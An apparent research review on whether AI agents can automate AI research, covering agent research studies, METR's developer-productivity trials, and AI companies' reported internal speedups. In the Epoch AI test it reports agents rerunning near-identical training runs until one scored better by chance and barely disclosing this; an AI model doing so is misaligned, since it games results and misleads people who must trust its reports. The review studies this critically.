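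Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPU time for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

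The agents began with reasonable ideas, which both graders said resembled their own early approaches. They then tested these ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and, with 110 hours left, began to argue that no good detector of the kind it wanted existed. A reviewer agent raised many of the same flaws as the human graders and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Research taste includes recognizing when a failed test is only weak evidence against an idea, and an agent without that skill can discard its own good ideas.

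Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. The evidence still comes from only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But the results contradicted one of the team's expectations. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed almost all their errors.

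*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that does not depend on graders' opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method.

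On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all. A person would have to check every result, which reduces the value of delegating the work.

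Poor taste is only part of the explanation. Some of the difficulty seems to be in carrying out the right idea, since newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's models can do, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

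The comparison also favors humans, because SDPO became the benchmark after it had worked, while many human attempts to invent a training method lead nowhere. A fairer test would give several human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours and count how many came close to SDPO. Still, the result shows that these agents could not reliably produce an advance of that size on their own, which full automation of AI research would require.

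### Practice and volume

Anthropic argues that taste may be just another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. An AI could improve with practice by predicting the outcomes of thousands of small experiments, running them and learning from its mistakes, and every copy can use what one copy has learned. A human researcher may see only a few hundred results in a career. Foster and colleagues used language models with no special training for the task, so training on results might make them considerably better at it.

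Stronger models already handle experimental results with more care. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Almost all the models found similar ideas. The weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad run, or mistook their own crashes for evidence against it. The stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and went back to old failures when the rest of the method had changed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this skill. The Prime Intellect results suggest that it improves as models do, at least when experiments need little compute and have a clear score.

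Open-ended research rarely has a clear score, but AI reviewers might provide one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI systems judge research better than they produce it, developers could use those judgments to train AI systems to do better research. Their test cannot show whether this would work, because both papers in it were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

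A more basic objection is that taste may become outdated. If it consists mostly of experience with past experiments, researchers must keep updating it as methods change. Experience with small models also may not carry over to large ones, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scales suggests. Good taste would then depend on continued experiments near the frontier, so a fixed stock of chips would limit taste as well as experiment throughput. The AI Futures Model leaves out this possibility because taste in the model depends only on effective compute. The omission matters a great deal for the taste-only singularity, in which taste is supposed to keep improving on the same chips.

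Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research even if it never develops good taste. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could concentrate on setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to AI. If the figure is 5%, each person could direct up to twenty times as much work as before.

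The extra work would still need chips. In the example of 100 ideas, researchers who choose at random need about 40 experiments to find two ideas that work, while those with good judgment need ten. Trying ideas in bulk is a reasonable substitute for taste when each test takes little compute, as with prompts or low-level code, but a poor one when a useful test requires training a model close to the frontier. Anthropic reports that its employees' work with AI has already produced far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them is becoming more important.

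### Results that would change minds

Measuring m would settle most of the argument about a taste-only singularity, and an AI company could measure it using experiments it has already run. The company would collect 100 recent experiments near the frontier that no model had seen in training, hide the results, and ask human researchers and successive AI models to pick ten each. Dividing the total improvement from each set of ten by the total from the median researcher's set would put people and AI on the same scale of taste. The rise from one model to the next would give m.

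Suppose β is 0.7. If effective compute grew tenfold and the newer model's picks were worth five times as much, m would equal β, and people who doubt that taste can drive an explosion would lose their main argument. If the picks were worth only 20% more, m would be about 0.08, and Lifland and Kokotajlo would have little reason to expect better taste to keep progress accelerating on fixed chips. A fast takeoff could still come from other sources.

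Kirgis and colleagues would probably want more than this, since their agents failed mainly after choosing an idea. Their argument implies a different test, in which agents take on many unpublished questions and the original authors judge whether the resulting papers deserve publication. If the original authors regularly accepted papers that agents wrote without human help, that would contradict the study's main finding. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models.

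Neither test would show whether volume can make up for poor taste, as Anthropic argues it can. A company could test this by randomly assigning its experiment compute either to projects that AI chooses or to projects that its researchers choose, with AI running all of them. If both groups produced equal gains per GPU-hour at the frontier, the company would no longer need people to choose its experiments, whether the AI had good taste or simply tried more ideas.

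## How much faster do developers work with AI?

AI systems can help people write code long before they can choose good experiments, and researchers can measure that help by timing people with and without AI. METR did this in the first half of 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of today's speedup. But the developers believed that AI had made them faster, which is a reason for caution about speedups that developers estimate themselves.

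### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were on average about ten years old, with more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do their normal work, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

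Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

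AI can lead developers to write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which raises output counts even if they get no more done. The time they need for a task is harder to distort if the task is chosen before the coin flip.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. The trial is strong evidence against a large speedup in this setting, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

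The developers had expected the opposite. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated a saving of 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts METR asked also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would save them time.

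### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, unclear evidence for ten and evidence against six, but they warn that the subgroups were too small for firm conclusions.

One of the five likely causes is overoptimism. Developers could always work without AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had known when it helped. Another likely cause is familiarity with the work. Developers lost more time on kinds of tasks they knew well, whereas one who had never used a particular feature of the Git version-control system thought that AI had saved three hours. A third is that developers relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked.

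The remaining two causes are the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. The projects also had high standards, which AI code often fails to meet even when it works. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark.

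Becker and colleagues found evidence against several technical explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and they rarely used AI when it was forbidden. Measuring time from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports gave nearly the same result.

The developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Easier work can feel faster, which would help explain why their estimates were so far off.

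### Objections to the trial

The study had only sixteen participants, and they may not have been typical. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy AI users might have declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant later said it would probably keep them out of future studies.

Participants also chose which tasks to submit. Becker and colleagues judged these tasks to be normal work, though somewhat shorter than usual. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. He or she also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as neat tasks, although AI might have helped more with them. If other developers made similar choices, the trial measured AI's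 effect on tasks that were less favorable to AI than their whole workload.

Another objection is that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used chatbots. Becker and colleagues reply that people with and without Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and that leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. There is very little evidence on longer experience. The one developer who seemed to have more than 50 hours of practice was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported over 100 hours of experience before the study, and including that person's tasks lowered the average speedup for experienced users to about zero.

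Becker and colleagues largely agree with their critics about the setting. They write that their result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in the same setting. The participant who wrote about the study thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

Earlier trials had found gains with weaker tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Output rose by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The two results can both be right, because this study counted finished work instead of timing fixed tasks and included many developers with less experience of their code.

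### Why the follow-up trial failed

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR reports that with AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time and new developers 4% less. The table converts the results of both trials into speeds, where a value above 1 means that developers were faster with AI.

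| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI | Confidence interval for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Neither of the newer results rules out a speed of 1, meaning no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

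A trial can miss most of the effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all ten is 27%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

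Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, also made it harder to measure how long each task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each person either always or never uses AI. The last design would remove much of the bias in choosing tasks but could make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI.

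*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger trial designed to avoid these problems. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. The company removed everyone's usual AI tools, and participants did not learn which AI tools, if any, they could use until they logged in. In August 2026, they had seven hours for 14 fixed programming tasks, which were scored with hidden tests. The trial's registration describes the design but gives no results.

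This trial will measure something different from METR's. Its developers didn't know the code in advance, so AI should help them more than it helped METR's experts. But Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the best model solved on its first attempt, which excludes some of the work where AI saves the most time.

### Time saved and value gained

As randomized trials became harder to run, METR looked for evidence that takes less effort to collect. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the person actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

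These figures are probably too high. METR checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of these, but most of its errors were overestimates. The transcripts also cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code. METR counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message in it, so long stretches of reading without typing would not count.

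The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials timed individual tasks, so they may have missed gains from working on several at once. But people may use the extra agents for less valuable work. METR asked one staff member about eight sets of code changes and found that projects the person would have skipped without AI made up 47% of the estimated time. If that work had no value, a 4x time saving would be worth only 2.1x.

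METR (2026) illustrates the difference between time and value with an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code. Each document or code change takes an hour until AI halves the time for code. The old workload of four documents and four code changes then takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still splits an eight-hour day evenly, it yields four documents and eight code changes. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain is 50%. The gain in value should lie between 33% and 50%, provided the engineer divides the time sensibly.

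The gap widens when AI makes some tasks very quick. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". An example is an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Estimates of how long today's work would have taken by hand are then large, even if much of that work matters little. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Prototypes and experiments made up 23% of the answers and internal tools 20%. Some of this work could be valuable in research, where a quick prototype can show whether an idea is worth a larger test.

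METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and, across three questions, 1.4x to 2x for value. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027.

The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and other respondents came from the personal networks of METR's staff. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

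Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their actual speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the 2026 survey made the same error, a reported 2x would be about 1.3x, and a reported 1.4x would mean no gain. The error may be smaller now, because people have more experience with AI and a large speedup is easier to notice than a small one, but nobody knows. AI companies' surveys of their own staff could be wrong in the same way.

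### From coding time to research output

The models of takeoff need to know how much AI increases research output, but the trials measure time spent on coding tasks. Amdahl's law gives a simple way to get from coding speed to the speed of a person's whole job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is a share p of a researcher's work and AI makes it s times as fast, the researcher's overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). For example, if coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Work that used to take eight hours now takes four hours and 24 minutes, and four of those hours are work that AI did not speed up. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's output.

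Amdahl's law uses the share of time a task took before AI. If coding took half of a developer's time, a 4x speedup on coding makes the developer 1.6x faster overall. METR's transcript analysis gives an example in which someone spends four hours a day coding with AI and four in meetings, and a 4x speedup on the coding yields 2.5x overall. This figure is larger because it assumes that the person still codes for four hours, and counts everything produced in that time as the hours it would have taken without AI. For a tenfold speedup on coding, METR's method gives 5.5x overall, compared with 1.8x under Amdahl's law.

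Amdahl's law assumes that people need coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, when AI speeds up coding, researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for example by testing an idea instead of thinking about it for longer. Kwa accounts for this with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. His formula gives the following results when coding initially takes half of researchers' time and they divide their time optimally.

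| Elasticity between coding and other work | Output when coding is 10 times as fast | Output when coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.25 | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 0.5 | 2.3x | 4x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |

Data on finished software suggest a low elasticity between AI's output and human effort. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. With all types of tools combined, developers saved 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people, such as reviewing code, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25.

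Kwa argues that the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5, because the company's code output has grown more than a lower value could plausibly explain. That argument depends on how much the extra code is worth. Kwa estimates that developers in the 2025 trial added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Demirer and colleagues studied software releases, and research may depend less on code review and more on quick tests. Neither Kwa's figure nor theirs is a direct measurement of the elasticity for AI research.

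In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Engineers who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. Most already had older AI tools available, so this is the gain from adding agents, not from AI as a whole. The study was not randomized, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that the number of completed changes does not measure the value they deliver.

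Greenblatt's rule of thumb for the effect of limited chips implies that a 1.8x labor uplift makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and a 3.2x uplift makes it 1.9 times as fast. If the 18% time saving in METR's follow-up applied to half of a researcher's work, labor uplift would be only 1.1x and research would go about 5% faster. Even a precise version of that trial would therefore have left most of the disagreement about takeoff unresolved.

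Developer trials don't measure gains from better-run experiments, which are the main source of the superhuman coder's speedup in "AI 2027". A trial that times people can also miss work that agents do on their own. If a company ran a thousand agents overnight, its employees might take just as long to do their own tasks, even though the company did far more research.

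## What do the AI companies report about their own speedups?

Anthropic and OpenAI can count the work that agents do autonomously because it runs on the companies' own systems. In 2026 both began to publish such figures, mostly on code, agents' running time and staff opinion, which are easier to measure than research progress. The numbers have risen very fast, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast.

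### Anthropic's figures

| Period | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Staff estimates of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median about 4x |
| May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8x |
| August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
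| Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45x |
| September 2026 | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% |

Anthropic reports that code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Output reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The 45x figure comes from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported on. A rise from 8x to 45x in one quarter is much steeper than the earlier trend, so part of it may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The 8x figure covers merged code, while the 45x figure covers code "contributed", which might also include scripts and experiments.

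The 8x figure is also an average across everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

Claude's share of the code is hard to convert into a speedup. If people had written the remaining tenth by hand in September, when total output was about 45 times the 2024 level, they would have been writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Anthropic explained in June that its tracking has gaps and that the lines it does not attribute to Claude include auto-generated code, so people probably write well below a tenth of the code by hand.

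The March poll surveyed 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. It covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work people do just because AI makes it quick. Anthropic finds the median answer of 4x plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. If employees overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain was about 2.7x.

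The 26% figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated AI's part in it on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

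A scale with so few levels can make steady improvement look sudden, because many tasks may move up a level within a few months. The judge might also overrate its own model. Even if the ratings are right, they show who does the work but not how fast it gets done. If the tasks that Claude led had once taken 26% of people's time and now took none, people would get only about 1.35 times as much done. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude work on together.

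### OpenAI's agents and Google's code

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

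Spending on agents is an input to research, and it rises just as much when the agents work on a bad idea. OpenAI's comparison of agents with people has the same problem. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day its research staff worked, up from less than one before June. In eight hours of running time, an agent might finish a week of human work or spend the whole time on an approach that fails.

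The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, OpenAI's experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run many of the extra experiments without agents.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. High-level planning made up a tiny share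 of agents' output in August, so people were still making most of the decisions that require research taste.

Epoch AI used the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check part of the reported speedup from outside the company. Language models estimated how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less or built differently without AI.

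There are far fewer public figures for Google DeepMind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. That figure covers all of Google, so it does not show how much AI speeds up research at Google DeepMind.

### Why more code is not the same as more research

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so Claude did not save the company four years.

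A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers might gain less than 2x even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so its quality would have had to fall a lot for the guess to be right. Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. That answers the objection about quality, but a well-written tool can still be of little use to research.

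More code also creates more work for the people who check it, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

### Kwa's conversion

The most careful attempt to convert code into labor uplift is a July 2026 note by Kwa, based on the 8x figure. He makes four simplifying assumptions: researchers spent half their time coding before AI, AI helps only with code, a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The simplest version of his model is

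research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, labor uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This version sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1. Kwa then lets the elasticity, σ, take other values. With M for the growth in code output, g for the speedup in each hour of coding, and U for labor uplift, his formulas are

U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

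M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Since researchers produce eight times as much code (M = 8), the elasticity of substitution between code and other work (σ) determines both the coding speedup (g) and the uplift (U). If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, their coding time falls from 50% to 17%, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding and need a smaller speedup. At an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time coding and do it 4.8 times as fast. The uplift is almost the same in both cases, 2.75 in the first and 2.91 in the second.

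The close agreement is a coincidence that comes from M being 8. When the elasticity σ is near 1, its effect on uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa therefore assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that neither kind easily replaces the other. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, the 8x figure requires a speedup of 23x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code. Uplift then falls to about 2.5. It would be 2.3 if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, and 2.7 if it used to take 30%.

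The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before, since AI may use more lines for the same job. Kwa corrects for this with a rough factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial, which reduces the growth in real output from 8x to 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the growth than this, because output more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code.

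Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, thinks these problems could be larger. In his example, AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, so engineers produce about 2.5 times as much useful code. Under the simplest version of Kwa's model, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI doesn't speed up other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

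### What 45 times as much code would mean

Applying Kwa's first set of formulas to the third-quarter figure gives a much wider range, because 45 is far from e².

| Elasticity | Uplift if code output is 8x | Uplift if code output is 45x | Coding speedup needed for 45x | Share of time spent coding at 45x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 550x | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 116x | 19% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 45x | 50% |
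| 2 | 2.9 | 12 | 23x | 96% |

The first and last rows are hard to believe because engineers would have to spend almost none or almost all of their time on code. The middle rows give an uplift of roughly 5 to 7. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for converting labor uplift into research speed, an uplift of 6.7 makes research nearly three times as fast. That conflicts with Anthropic's judgment, midway through the same quarter, that its research was not yet going twice as fast.

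One explanation is that new code is worth much less than old code. Under the same rule, research goes less than twice as fast only if uplift is below about 3.5. At an elasticity of 1, useful code would have to have grown no more than about 12-fold, so the average new line would be worth little more than a quarter of a line from 2024.

Another explanation is that labor contributes less to progress than Greenblatt's rule assumes. When Anthropic reported the 4x staff estimate for Mythos Preview, it added that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about 5x would be enough, and Kwa uses 3.5x. If the pace of progress is a fixed power of uplift, a 4x uplift multiplies the pace by 1.3 using Anthropic's estimate, 1.8 using Redwood Research's and 2.1 using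 Kwa's. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

Redwood Research's post also questions the 4x figure itself. Taken literally, the figure means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast would be. If that were true, the writer would expect powerful AI much sooner.

### METR's review of an earlier staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

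Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a survey of 16 people whose estimates of their own gain ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. With so few people and such a wide range, a different group of 16 could easily have given a different median.

METR also found that the risk report had counted one missing answer as a no. It objected, too, that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

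METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Anthropic's poll of 130 employees, run before METR's review, already had a much larger sample, but a larger sample cannot correct an error that most respondents share. In June, Anthropic also cited METR's research when it warned that staff might overestimate their gains.

### Incentives to report high and low numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest because they sell the tools whose effects they report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* raises this concern about OpenAI's figures on its own use of Codex. Anthropic's 45x figure appears in a document for prospective investors. Inventing a number there would be legally risky, but a company can still choose which accurate numbers to publish, and code output is among the most flattering measures.

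The companies may also want the public to take rapid progress seriously. Anthropic published its September measurements while its chief executive was calling for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for one too (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Evidence of fast automation supports the case for a slowdown.

A safety threshold instead gives a company a reason to report a smaller speedup. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress and the increase is sustained. In April 2026, the company said that Mythos Preview was "well short" of this. Passing the threshold would bring more scrutiny and could require costly safeguards, so Anthropic has a reason to prefer assumptions that keep its estimate below 2x. Changing only the assumed contribution of labor can move the estimate from 1.3x to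 2.1x. Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose its assumption for this reason.

Growth in computing power does not count toward the threshold either. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while labor uplift reaches 3.5x. Research would go about five times as fast, but AI labor alone would only double its speed, so Anthropic would just be reaching the threshold.

The commercial incentive favors high counts of code and high estimates from staff, while the threshold favors a low estimate of overall progress. Together they could explain why Anthropic reports 45 times as much code but research that is less than twice as fast. Slow code review and a shortage of chips for experiments could also explain this without any bias.

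### Measures that would show more

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Ten of them concern how much of the research AI does or how fast AI progresses.

| Proposed measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is longer and less clearly defined |
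| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | The pace of software progress | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | Speedups on different kinds of work | Answers are subjective |
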